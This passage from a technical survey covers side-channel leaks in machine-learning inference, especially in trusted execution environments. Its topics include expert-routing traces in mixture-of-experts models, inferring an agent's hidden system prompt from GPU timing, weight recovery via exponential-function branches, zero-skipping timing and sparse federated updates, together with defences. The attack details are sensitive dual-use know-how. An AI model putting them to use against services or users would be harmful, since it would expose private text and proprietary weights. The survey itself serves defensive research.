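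Many of the errors kept the meaning, such as "home" for "house", but others changed a fact, as when "1999" became "1989" in one reply. The model uses similar experts for similar tokens. Only 87 of its 1,664 experts behaved measurably differently for the digits 1 and 2, while 333 did for "I" and a semicolon. Routing may therefore reveal the subject of a reply more reliably than an exact number in it. The tokenizer's trace is more dangerous for numbers, since Hornetz and colleagues recovered complete card details from it.

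**Competing programs.** Other copies of the model running on the same machine made the expert sequence harder to measure. One extra copy lowered the share of correctly identified experts from 99.2% to 91.2% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 85.1% on the GPU. Three lowered it to 81.4% and 68.3%, and a fourth made no difference because the machine could run only three at once. Ding and colleagues did not report how much text an observer could recover from these poorer traces. They expected competing programs to have little effect on the load measurements.

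Routing also leaks information about images. A classifier given expert loads recorded directly from DeepSeek-VL2, a model that accepts images, inferred 40 facial attributes (such as whether the person wore glasses) with an average accuracy of 85%. It picked the right person out of 300 celebrities 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

### How far these results apply to a TEE

Ding and colleagues' observer was a co-tenant, not the host of a TEE. On the main processor, it shared a core and a copy of the model's library with the victim. On the GPU, it also had access to performance counters or to the same GPU's address translations. No published experiment appears to have recovered expert choices from inside a TEE. (A later section covers *GATEBLEED* (2025), whose timing method told two experts apart perfectly when their depths differed by at least eight layers, but most MoE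 models have experts of equal size.)

When a model runs on the main processor, a TEE removes the co-tenant's access but leaves the host with better tools. The page method in *MoEcho* would not work as described, because a program outside the TEE does not share the model's private memory. However, the host can cause page faults itself. Hornetz and colleagues used page faults on TDX to help identify single vocabulary entries, and a 17.3 MB expert is a far easier target because it spans about eight pages even at the 2 MB page size that virtual machines often use. An operator should assume that a malicious host can read the routing trace, although nobody has measured how well.

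Neither GPU method carries over directly to a confidential GPU, because NVIDIA's confidential mode disables kernel profiling and blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory. But when a model is too large for its GPU, some servers keep the experts in main memory and copy over the ones they need. The host may then learn the routing from the pages the program reads or from the number and timing of the transfers.

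Splitting the model across several machines creates another exception. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if each device holds different experts, an observer may only need to see which device is busy to infer the routing. Encryption also doesn't hide the volume of traffic between devices, which depends on how many tokens each expert receives.

### Hidden instructions

A token's routing depends on the text before it, so it can also reveal that earlier text. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an ordinary shared GPU, using an AI agent whose system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) told it either to ask the user before taking important actions or to go ahead. The model processed this instruction before the measurement began, and the text that followed was identical in both cases.

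Another program on the same GPU could tell which of two instructions was in force with a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the model gave the same answer under both instructions. The software ran each selected expert separately, so the running time depended on how many different experts the text needed.

The observer knew the wording of both instructions, had already timed the same tasks under each, and knew the order of the requests, which came one at a time. Its measurements also tripled the time the model took, from 2.5 seconds to 7.5. The result shows that an observer can tell which of two known system prompts is in use from very little information, but it does not show that an observer could recover an unknown prompt.

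### Membership in the training data

Routing can also help reveal what data a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training set, which matters if, for instance, a hospital has fine-tuned a model on patient records. Tan, Liu and colleagues asked in *When Routing Reveals Membership* (October 2026) whether routing makes such attacks more accurate.

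The researchers gave the attacker the model's output probabilities and a summary of its routing, such as a service might expose for monitoring. The attacker also fine-tuned similar models on its own data to learn how familiar and unfamiliar texts differ. The researchers tested three models on three kinds of text and set the attack to wrongly flag at most 1% of texts.

The attack was already strong without routing information, but adding it increased the share of training texts detected in all nine cases, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For the OLMoE model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%.

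In one further test relevant to TEEs, the attacker saw only how often the model selected each expert, without the router's scores, and the gains were about as large (2.8 to 10.4 points). This frequency is the expert's load divided by the number of tokens, which a host might observe during prefill. A host that is also a customer of the service could submit a text and watch the routing, but it would still need the output probabilities, which many services do not return.

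In the second test, the researchers left the router unchanged during fine-tuning. Routing still added 9.0 points. Fine-tuning changes the vectors that enter the router, so a service cannot prevent the leak by freezing the router.

### Comparing the defences

The table uses gpt-oss-20b's routing, which sends each token to four of 32 experts. "Expert work" is the number of times an expert processes a token, relative to an unprotected model.

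| Defence | Expert work | What the host can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Run every expert on every token | 8 times | Nothing from the routing |
| Fixed number of places per expert | 1.25 times with 25% spare places | Nothing from the load, but some tokens lose an expert |
| Pad to the busiest expert | Depends on the text | The busiest expert's load in each layer |
| Large batches | Unchanged | The batch's total load on each expert |
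| Shuffle the experts' locations | Unchanged, plus the cost of moving weights | How often the program reads each location, and which ones together |
| Add noise to the routing | Unchanged | A less accurate trace |

### Running every expert

The program can run all 32 experts and multiply the outputs of the 28 unselected ones by zero. The trace is then the same for every text of a given length. Running all n experts instead of only the k selected ones multiplies the expert computation by n/k, which is 32/4 = 8 here and 64/6 ≈ 10.7 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite.

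The whole model slows down by less than its expert layers do, because attention and the other layers take as long as before. If it ran every expert, DeepSeek-V2 Lite would use all 16.4 billion of its weights for each token instead of 2.8 billion, about 5.9 times as many. With that much extra work, a service might do better with a dense model, which already has a fixed trace and can make good use of every weight it reads.

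### Fixed capacity

A method that needs less computation gives every expert the same number of slots. For a 512-token prompt, the router makes 512 × 4 = 2,048 selections, an average of 64 per expert. If the program gives each expert 80 slots and fills the empty ones with dummy tokens, each expert always processes 80 tokens, and total expert work is 1.25 times the minimum.

If the router sends 100 tokens to one expert, 20 of them do not fit. These tokens skip that expert and use only their other three experts, which may make the model less accurate. Guaranteeing that no token loses an expert requires giving every expert 512 places, which again takes eight times as much computation.

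The program also has to move each token to its place without revealing where it went. It could do this with conditional moves and full scans, as for a small table. Token vectors are much smaller than experts, so the overhead should be acceptable.

Fixed capacity does not help a service that generates one reply at a time. Each expert needs at least one place, so all 32 experts would have to run for a token that selects only four. With 64 replies in progress, each expert receives eight tokens on average, and giving each one ten places would again require 1.25 times the minimum computation.

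*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) balances the experts' loads to hide routing in a system that computes on encrypted data. It reports 2.8 to 3.5 times lower latency than a dense baseline, with minimal loss of accuracy, on three models of 6.9 to 16.4 billion parameters. The accuracy result is encouraging for TEEs, but the speedup does not carry over to them because cryptographic systems spend their time differently.

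Capacity limits can create a new leak if different users' tokens compete for the same places. One user's tokens can then affect which of another user's tokens lose their expert, and so change that user's output. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered users' prompts by exploiting how one kind of router handled ties. A service should therefore give each user a separate set of places.

### Padding to the busiest expert

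The program can avoid dropping tokens by waiting until it knows the loads, then padding every expert to match the busiest. In the knee example, the loads were 2, 3, 2 and 1. Padding raises them all to 3, so the experts do 12 units of work instead of 8. Running every expert on every token would take 16 units.

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how well this works for a 15.1-billion-parameter DNA model that has eight experts in each of its 24 layers and uses two per token. The system is cryptographic and does not use a TEE. The user's computer does the routing and sends encrypted vectors to servers that hold the experts. The servers cannot read the vectors, but a coordinating machine sees how many go to each expert (the expert load).

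A classifier that saw only these counts tried to tell which of 16 organisms a stretch of 1,024 tokens came from:

| Padding | Classifier accuracy | Work compared with the basic system |
|---|---|---|
| Counts rounded up to a multiple of 256 (basic system) | 54.9% | 1.00 |
| All experts padded to the busiest, in steps of 256 | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| All experts padded to the busiest, in steps of 16 | 25.0% | 0.95 |
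| Full padding | 6.25% (chance) | 2.71 |

Padding each expert's load to match the busiest expert's removed most of the leak but increased the work by 38%. In the complete system, padding raised the time for 1,024 tokens from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds.

The busiest expert's load remains visible in each layer, and it reveals more for longer inputs. With 4,096 tokens, the classifier was right 23.3% of the time even with padding in steps of 256. Finer steps save work but reveal the load more precisely, which explains the 25.0% accuracy in the third row. A strict leakage contract would have to either list the busiest load as public or require full padding.

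The work ratios would probably be higher in a TEE. The basic system already wastes some work by rounding up to 256, which lowers the ratios for the padded versions. With two of eight experts per token and no rounding, full padding would require four times the work of the basic system.

### Large batches

A large batch hides which experts run, because nearly all of them do. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, the expected number of experts in use for a batch of B tokens is

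n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^B).

| Tokens processed together | Experts in use, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 21.0 |
| 32 | 31.6 |
| 64 | 32.0 |

With 64 tokens, a host that records only which experts the program read learns almost nothing. Real routers distribute tokens less evenly than this assumes, so rarely used experts would stay idle more often.

The load still varies. The 64 tokens produce 256 selections, an average of eight per expert, but in a batch with several medical questions, one expert may get 15 and another three. The busier expert takes longer and reads more token vectors. In Yang and Liu's test with 12 organisms, the rounded load counts gave no information at 256 tokens, but the classifier was right 58.6% of the time at 1,024 tokens and 82.7% at 4,096.

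Those tokens all came from one input. In a batch with several users, the host sees only the sum of their loads, which makes it harder to learn about any one of them. This protection is weak if the host can send requests, because it knows their text and can work out their loads and subtract them from the total. The protection would also weaken when batches are small, as they would be at night for a service with few customers at that time. Batching is therefore a useful addition to a defence such as fixed capacity, which needs large batches to keep its overhead low.

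### Shuffling and noise

Nuriyev and Kulp suggest periodically moving the experts to new places in memory so that the host cannot tell which is which. This has the same weakness as a secret hash for an embedding table, because between moves the host can identify experts by how often they run and which ones run together. Moving the experts after every token would prevent this, but the program would have to copy all the weights each time.

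Ding and colleagues suggest running the experts in a random order. This confuses only an observer who identifies experts by their place in the order, not a host that sees memory addresses.

Adding noise to the router's scores makes the model sometimes pick a different expert. Neither Nuriyev and Kulp nor Ding and colleagues measured how this affects the model's answers, but both warn that it could make them worse. The noise test suggests that an observer could still recover much of the text under moderate noise. If a user sent similar requests many times, the observer could also average the noise away.

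Tan and colleagues tested noise in a related case, where a service publishes routing statistics for monitoring. They added noise to the statistics after the model had finished. A strong setting cut the membership attack's gain from 8.4 points to 1.6, but the correlation between the published and true loads fell to 0.59. They found no setting that removed the leak and kept the statistics accurate. Keeping per-request routing out of logs, or protecting the logs as carefully as the text, is safer. Neither protects against a host that watches the model's memory.

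### Fused kernels

Some software launches a separate GPU program for each selected expert, so the number and timing of launches reveal routing. Other software combines the experts into a fixed series of programs. Fu and colleagues checked one such implementation, in the vLLM server, and found the same 216 launches in each of 360 decoding steps. This removes one source of leakage without extra expert computation.

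The combined version does not make the trace oblivious, because its GPU programs still read only the selected experts' weights, so the addresses and possibly the running time depend on the text. Fu and colleagues did not test their attack on it. The combined version is a sensible choice for a confidential GPU, where the host cannot see addresses in the GPU's memory, but it is not enough on a CPU.

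### Selecting an expert privately

The program could also fetch the chosen expert without revealing which one it is, then run only that expert. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, do this with cryptography, for a user who hides the input from the server that owns the weights. The user and the server jointly compute a list t that has a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others, in a form that neither can read. The server then computes

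W = Σ_i t_i × W_i

over all the experts' weights W_i. With t = (0, 0, 1, 0), the result is W_3, still encrypted. The server uses it to process the token without learning that it was the third expert.

Shen and colleagues compared this with BumbleBee, an earlier system that has to run every expert. They used a small model that picks one expert per token, on a fast local network, with an input of eight tokens:

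| | 32 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, time | 3.51 min | 9.76 min |
| SecMoE, time | 2.04 min | 2.52 min |
| BumbleBee, data exchanged | 2.04 GB | 5.81 GB |
| SecMoE, data exchanged | 0.84 GB | 0.82 GB |

Private selection makes extra experts almost free in this setting, though two minutes for eight tokens is far too slow for a chat service.

Most of SecMoE's saving would disappear in a TEE. SecMoE is faster because the server can do the selection by itself, whereas running an expert requires the two parties to exchange a lot of data. Inside a TEE, the program would select an expert by scanning every weight once with conditional moves, which is about as much work as using every weight to process one token.

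An ORAM would not help either, because there are too few experts. A Path ORAM with 32 leaves has six levels, so with four slots per bucket, each path has room for 24 experts. The program would read and rewrite one path for each of the four selections, moving 192 experts' worth of data per layer. Reading all 32 experts once would move one sixth as much.

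## Activation functions, skipped zeros and sparse updates

Table lookups and expert routing leak because the program uses a secret to choose which memory location to access. Dense layers avoid this, but the program may still branch when a number is negative, skip a multiplication when a number is zero, or send only the largest numbers in a long list. The trace then carries information about those numbers.

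### How ReLU reveals the class of an image

Each neuron in a dense layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then passes the sum through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. The machine learning library Torch implemented ReLU with a branch that overwrites a number only if that number is at or below zero. A host that sees which numbers the program overwrites learns which neurons were active.

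In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) studied what this reveals about images that users send to a model in an SGX enclave. They assumed an observer with the complete address trace, and noted that a host could collect similar information through page faults or cache timing. The observer sent up to 10,000 images of its own and trained a simple classifier to predict each image's class from the branches in the model's last layers. On images outside its training set, the classifier was right 97% of the time for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, with ten classes each. The models' own accuracy was 99% and 79%. The last layers are enough because images of the same class activate similar neurons there.

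The fix is to replace the branches with conditional moves. Grover and colleagues found that Torch's data-dependent branches all had the same form: they either assign a value or do nothing. Such branches appeared in 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions, in max-pooling (which keeps the largest number in each small patch of an image) and in the final step that picks the most likely class. Grover and colleagues could therefore write a tool that finds and replaces them automatically.

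Grover and colleagues report an average overhead of 17.18% over 11 image models. That figure compares the protected model inside SGX with an ordinary model outside it, so it includes the overhead of SGX itself. Four of the models show how little the conditional moves contribute:

| Model | Outside SGX (s) | Inside SGX (s) | Inside SGX with conditional moves (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.387 |
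| AlexNet | 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.885 |
| DenseNet | 3.08 | 5.60 | 5.639 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 | 6.19 | 6.207 |

On average, the conditional moves added about 1% overhead. Most of the remaining overhead came from page swapping in models that needed more than the 90 MB of protected memory available on the test machine. Later server processors have much more, and Umar and colleagues ran recommendation models of tens of gigabytes inside SGX. The 1% figure is therefore a better estimate of this defence's overhead today.

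### Recovering weights from an exponential function

Grover and colleagues considered two other activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, safe without modification. The formula for sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), contains no conditions, but the standard routines for computing e^−x contain branches. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used those branches to recover a model's secret weights from a real SGX enclave.

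The exponential function in SGX's maths library can finish in 11 ways. If the input is above 88.72168, the result is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and the function stops after 17 instructions. If the input is below about −104, the result rounds to zero and the function stops after 18. Other inputs take longer, and several narrow ranges near zero have their own instruction counts. A host can get an exact count by interrupting an SGX enclave after every instruction and recording which page it was using. The host therefore learns which range each neuron's sum fell in.

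A range says little about the weights, but a boundary between two ranges says a lot, because the sum there has a known value. For a neuron with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, a point on the upper boundary gives the equation

w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = 88.72168.

If the instruction count of a neuron with one weight and no bias changes when the input reaches 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.584. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, including the bias, so 12 suitable boundary points determine all of them.

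Spielman and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 11 inputs and 100 neurons, for a total of 1,200 parameters. The host also acted as a customer and chose the inputs. Finding one boundary takes a series of queries that close in on it, and more queries locate it more precisely.

| Queries per parameter | Queries in total | Average error | Largest error |
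|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18,000 | 27% | 15,604% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

The totals leave out some preliminary queries. A few weights had large errors even when the average error was tiny, possibly because very small weights cause numerical problems. This method does not use the model's output, whereas earlier methods of copying a model through its public interface needed its output probabilities and about 100 queries per parameter.

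However, the researchers recovered only the first layer of the insurance network. They also tried a network with two sigmoid layers and again recovered only the first. For one neuron in the second layer, they found 35 boundary points for only five unknowns, but could not solve the equations because they could not tell positive sums from negative ones. Deeper layers are generally harder to recover because sigmoid only produces numbers between 0 and 1, so the sums in the next layer may never reach a boundary.

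The method also requires that the customer can send arbitrarily large numbers, so a service that scales its inputs to a fixed range blocks the fast search. The method would not apply directly to a language model, which accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, because a customer cannot move a neuron's sum smoothly towards a boundary. The branches would still reveal the range each sum falls in, and if the model's weights are public, an observer could use those ranges to learn something about the user's text.

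The attack relies on interrupting the enclave after each instruction, known as single-stepping. Intel's AEX-Notify, an SGX feature on recent processors, is designed to prevent this, but each enclave has to opt in, and an attacker can still use page faults. Other researchers have shown similar single-stepping on virtual machines protected by SEV and TDX, so moving the model to one of these does not remove the problem.

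### Which libraries branch on secret values

Spielman and colleagues also examined common machine learning libraries by reading their compiled code and running it. Softmax, in the last column, turns a list of scores into probabilities, and language models use it in every attention layer.

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, unoptimized | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
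| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimized for size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow | Safe | Unclear | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not offered | Leaks | Safe if the program detects AVX |

"Safe" here means that the instructions and addresses do not depend on the data. A single instruction may still take longer for some values than others, which the survey did not measure. The survey's table lists TensorFlow's exponential as safe, but its text describes the function as calling a standard routine that branches, so it is unclear whether the function is safe.

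The first two rows differ only in a compiler setting. As in Intel's test, the compiler produced a conditional move with optimization and a branch without it. The branch changes the instruction count by one. TensorFlow Lite Micro's developers did not write the function with either outcome in mind.

PyTorch's softmax uses a maths library that has several versions of each function and picks one after checking which instructions the processor supports. If the library finds AVX, Intel's instructions for processing several numbers at once, it picks a version without branches. But inside an SGX enclave, the answer to that check usually comes from the host. A malicious host could falsely report that the processor lacks AVX, so that the library picks the version that leaks. A cautious developer would select the branch-free version when building the program and have the program refuse to run without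 it.

TensorFlow's sigmoid and PyTorch's softmax are safe because vector instructions apply the same steps to many numbers at once, which leaves little room for branches. Their developers wanted speed and the protection is a side effect, so a later version could lose it without anyone noticing.

### Activation functions with a fixed running time

Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, designed activation functions to take the same time for every input. They replace tanh with a fraction that needs only a fixed series of additions and multiplications and one division:

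tanh(x) ≈ x × (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305).

At x = 1, this gives 0.761594, which matches the true value to six decimal places. The fraction is inaccurate for large inputs, where tanh is almost exactly 1 or −1, so the program computes the fraction for every input and then uses bitwise operations to choose between it and the limiting value. The same code can be used to compute sigmoid, which equals (1 + tanh(x/2))/2, Swish, which is x times sigmoid, and an approximation of GELU. Swish and GELU are common in language models.

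On a small ARM processor, all five tested functions, including ReLU, took exactly 108 clock cycles for every input. ReLU would normally be much faster, so it needs dummy arithmetic to take as long as the others. The dummy arithmetic hides which function the model uses, so a service that treats its architecture as public can leave it out. The approximated functions ran faster than the standard library's versions, so the protection did not slow them down.

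Tyvodar and colleagues also tested an older defence that adds random delays. An observer who had first timed known functions could still tell ReLU, sigmoid and tanh apart. Random delays, like other noise, make timing differences harder to measure but don't remove them.

A server processor is much more complicated than the one tested, so equal cycle counts would need a separate check there. The design should still carry over to server processors because it has no branches or table lookups.

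### Skipping multiplications by zero

ReLU produces many zeros, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. *SCNN* (Parashar, Rhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip for image models that skips zeros in both the weights and the activations. In their evaluation, it was 2.7 times as fast and 2.3 times as energy-efficient as a comparable chip that did all the multiplications. Such a chip would lose roughly those gains if it stopped skipping zeros.

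Some chips also leave out the zeros when they write a layer's output to memory. Encryption hides the numbers but not how many of them there are. As one input to a neuron changes and the others stay at zero, the count changes when the neuron's sum crosses zero. At that point

w x + b = 0, so w/b = −1/x.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of such leaks, describes how Hua and colleagues used these zero crossings in 2018 to work out the ratios of weights to biases. The crossings reveal only ratios because a neuron's sum would still cross zero at the same inputs if its weights and bias all doubled. The exponential function reveals more because its boundary is at 88.72, which the doubled neuron would reach at different inputs.

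Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (*Leaky Nets*, 2021) found the same crossings on microcontrollers by measuring how long ReLU took. One of their test neurons had a weight of 0.2598 and a bias of −50.9. Its timing changed when the input reached 196, because 196 × 0.2598 ≈ 50.9, which cancels the bias. They combined this with the duration of individual multiplications, which on one chip depended on the digits of the weight. The neuron's recovered weights and bias were all about four times too large, but their ratios were right. They obtained these timings by measuring the chip's power consumption, which requires physical access.

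The pattern of zeros can also reveal a layer's design. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack that compares the number of non-zero results at the edge of an image with the number in the middle. The counts differ because part of the filter hangs over the edge, and an attacker can infer the filter's size from the difference.

### What skipped zeros reveal about inputs

Maji and colleagues also used skipped multiplications to recover inputs. This worked for handwritten digits, where most of the image is blank and the zeros trace the outline, but not for images in general.

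An observer who only wants to know what an image shows needs much less. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, simulated an observer who counts the non-zero numbers in each channel (the output of one filter) of each layer. The observer runs its own images through a copy of the model and trains a classifier on the counts. The table shows how often the classifier's first guess matched the model's answer.

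| Model and images | Classes | Exact counts | Counts in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 24.4% | 19.7% |

The last column gives the accuracy for a simulated observer who can only count cache lines, each of which holds several numbers. It is lower but still far above chance. With whole channels skipped instead of single numbers, the choice of channels still revealed the answer 61.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on a real machine.

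In these cases, the software or a specialized chip skips the zeros. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used processors also finish sooner when more of the numbers are zero, even though the program specifies the full multiplication. The effect appeared with two sets of Intel instructions, AVX and AMX, and on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. A dense layer's running time may therefore vary even though its access pattern is fixed.

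Their observer is an ordinary customer who measures how long the service takes to reply. The service looks up a private fact about a person, such as a medical procedure, and feeds it to the model without showing it to the customer. The fact changes how many activations are zero, which changes the response time. With hospital records, the observer picked the correct surgical procedure from ten options 61% of the time on the Intel processor and 70% on the A100. Accuracy on the A100 was 45% for five kinds of marital status and 25% for 11 kinds of organ scan.

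These figures probably overstate what timing alone reveals. The observer's classifier also received the model's answer and other known facts about the person, and Asher and colleagues compared it only with random guessing. For example, it identified Caesarean sections 99% of the time, but someone who knows a patient's age and sex would already do well without the timing. A better comparison would be a classifier with the same information except the timing.

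In a separate test on small dense networks, accuracy generally rose with model size, from 50% for a network with 336 parameters to 99% for one with about a million. But a network with 264,704 parameters leaked slightly less than one with 66,816.

Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences. The researchers estimate that turning off zero-skipping on AMX would double the running time and use up to 25% more energy per operation. They propose delaying every reply until the longest possible time has passed, which added 7.24% to the average response time.

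That delay hides the computation time from a customer or a network observer, who sees only when the reply arrives. The host of a TEE can still tell when the real computation ended by watching for the processor to go idle. To prevent this, the program would have to fill the remaining time with work that looks like the rest of the model's computation. None of these experiments ran inside a TEE.

### Language models with sparse activations

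Most language models leave little for software to skip. Swish and GELU are exactly zero only when their input is zero, apart from rounding, so nearly every activation counts. But some models use ReLU or set small activations to zero, so that the program needs only a fraction of the weights for each token. Such a model computes

y = Σ_j a_j v_j,

where a_j is the activation of neuron j and v_j is the list of weights that carries it to the next layer. If a_j is zero, the program does not have to read v_j. A host that sees which lists the program reads learns which neurons were active. A list of 2,048 two-byte weights fills a page, so page faults could be enough.

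This is the same kind of leak as expert routing, with each neuron acting as a tiny expert. If 819 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active, the set of active neurons could reveal up to about 3,800 bits per token, compared with 15 bits for the expert choices in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. As with experts, the true amount must be far lower. Even so, Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most tokens from expert choices, which are a much coarser record.

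Asher and colleagues did not test a language model, and no published experiment seems to have recovered text from a sparse language model's activation pattern yet, inside or outside a TEE. An operator should still assume that the pattern reveals the text.

Dense computation removes the leak from the access pattern. If a tenth of the neurons are active, it reads ten times as many of the weights v_j for a single reply. The increase is much smaller on a busy server. With 32 tokens in a batch and independent activations, about 97% of neurons would be active for at least one token, so even a program that skips inactive neurons would have to read nearly all the weights.

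If the developer removes some weights after training, the resulting zeros are in the same places for every input, so skipping them reveals nothing about the user's text. It does show the host which weights are zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the leakage contract lists the weights as secret.

### Sparse updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which averages the updates. An update can reveal a lot about the client's data, so some designs average the updates inside a TEE.

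If each client sends a change for every parameter, the server adds them up in a fixed order and the access pattern reveals nothing. But updates are as large as the model, and clients often save bandwidth by sending only the largest changes, each with the number of the parameter it belongs to. The server then runs

total[index] = total[index] + value

for each pair, and the address reveals the index. Kato and colleagues showed that these indices can reveal which kinds of data a client has. A client whose photographs all show cats and lorries changes different parameters from one with photographs of ships. A server with a few labelled images of its own can work out which parameters each label tends to change, then look for the closest match.

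In one test, each client had images from two of 100 classes and sent the largest 1.25% of its changes. The server identified the classes with about 90% accuracy or better. Sending only 0.3% saved more bandwidth but made the leak worse. The server was then right almost every time, because the few largest changes are the most characteristic. The server also needed little data of its own. For handwritten digits, 100 images worked nearly as well as 10,000.

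Kato and colleagues assumed that an attacker could obtain the lists of indices and did not record them from a running enclave. The attack worked about as well when the attacker could see only cache lines instead of exact indices. It was less successful at identifying all of a client's classes when the client had many. The models were small, with at most about 200,000 parameters.

Clients can avoid the leak by choosing at random which changes to send, since the indices then don't depend on their data. However, the model learns less from each update, especially when clients send under 1% of their changes.

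### Adding up sparse updates without revealing the indices

The simplest oblivious method scans all the totals for each change that arrives and uses a conditional move to alter only the matching one. With n clients, k changes per client and d parameters, this takes n × k × d steps. Kato and colleagues made the method up to 16 times faster by touching only one number in each cache line. This is safe only if the host cannot tell which four-byte word in a line was accessed. Otherwise, the host would learn the index's position within its line, which is 4 bits of the index.

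The faster method sorts the changes instead. Suppose the model has four parameters. One client sends +0.5 for parameter 2 and +0.1 for parameter 4, and another sends +0.3 for parameter 2 and −0.2 for parameter 1.

1. The program adds a zero for each of the four parameters, which makes eight entries.
2. It sorts the entries by parameter, using a sorting method that compares and swaps positions in a fixed order whatever they contain.
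3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbouring entries for the same parameter. The last entry for each parameter receives the total, and the others become dummies with a very large parameter number.
4. It sorts the list again. The dummies move to the end, and the first four entries are the totals: −0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.1.

The zeros in the first step guarantee that every parameter appears at least once, so the totals always end up in the same places. Conditional moves in the third step hide where one parameter ends and the next begins. Without them, the host could count how many clients had changed each parameter.

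The number of steps in sorting is proportional to (nk + d) × log²(nk + d). With 100 clients, a million parameters and 1% of changes sent, that is roughly 900 million steps. The simple scan needs a trillion, or about 60 billion with the cache-line shortcut. In tests on an SGX processor, sorting took a few seconds for a model of about this size. It was around ten times faster than scanning and more than ten times faster than a version built on Path ORAM.

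Sorting accesses scattered parts of memory, so it slows down sharply when the data outgrows the processor's cache or the enclave's protected memory. Kato and colleagues dealt with this by processing clients in groups. With a 50,890-parameter model and 3,000 clients in a round, groups of about 100 cut the time from 290 seconds to 10. The grouping does not depend on the data, so it reveals nothing new.

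They also considered a weaker guarantee, in which the program adds enough random dummy entries to blur the number of changes to each parameter. The number of dummies would have to grow with k × d, which makes this slower than hiding the indices completely.

The published timings stop at about a million parameters. By the formula above, a model with a billion would need roughly 2,000 times as much sorting, which would turn a few seconds into hours. At that size, it may be better for clients to send a change for every parameter and accept the extra traffic.

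## Early exit and speculative decoding

Skipping zeros changes a model's running time slightly. Early exit and speculative decoding change it much more, because they are designed to do less work on easy inputs. The running time then reveals how much work the input required, and the differences can be large enough to measure from hundreds of miles away.

An early-exit model has extra output layers partway through. At each one, the program computes a probability for every possible answer. If the highest probability is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the program returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. Some models instead exit when the entropy of the probabilities is low, which happens when one answer is much more likely than the others.

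### What the exit says about the input

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) tested image models that adapt their computation to the input. They ran the models on ordinary computers, not in a TEE. An observer on the same network as the user timed the encrypted replies. One task was to tell whether a photographed mole was benign or malignant, with equal numbers of each.

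The observer guessed the right class 47% of the time, no better than chance, when the model was AlexNet, an image model of fixed depth. The observer's accuracy rose to 70% with a version of AlexNet that had two early exits, and to 83% on the 27% of images that got the fastest replies. The early layers recognized benign moles more easily than malignant ones, so a fast reply usually meant a benign mole.

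The leak persisted over the public internet, with the server about 700 miles away. The observer was right for 85% of the images in the fastest group. To reduce noise, the researchers timed each image ten times when they built the observer's timing profile, but a real user may send an image only once. The server also handled one request at a time.

Early exit does not always leak this much. On a ten-class set of everyday images, the same network let the observer identify the class 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) point out in *FedLeaks* that an adversary may be able to influence a model's training, as a participant in federated learning could. A service that accepts updates from outsiders should therefore test for leakage again after training. Running time can also depend on the input in a network of fixed depth. In *On the Evaluation of User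 Privacy in Deep Neural Networks using Timing Side Channel*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) traced a leak in ordinary PyTorch networks to a branch in max-pooling and fixed it with two lines of code.

A stricter threshold sends fewer inputs out early, so it might seem safer. The results for MSDNet, another early-exit model, on the mole photographs show the opposite:

| Threshold | Model's accuracy | Running time (s) | Images in fastest group | Observer's accuracy, fastest group | Observer's accuracy, all images |
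|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 87.0% | 48.6 | 3.7% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Balanced | 86.8% | 46.5 | 20.8% | 89.3% | 68.1% |
| Relaxed | 83.3% | 37.1 | 49.3% | 67.0% | 64.4% |

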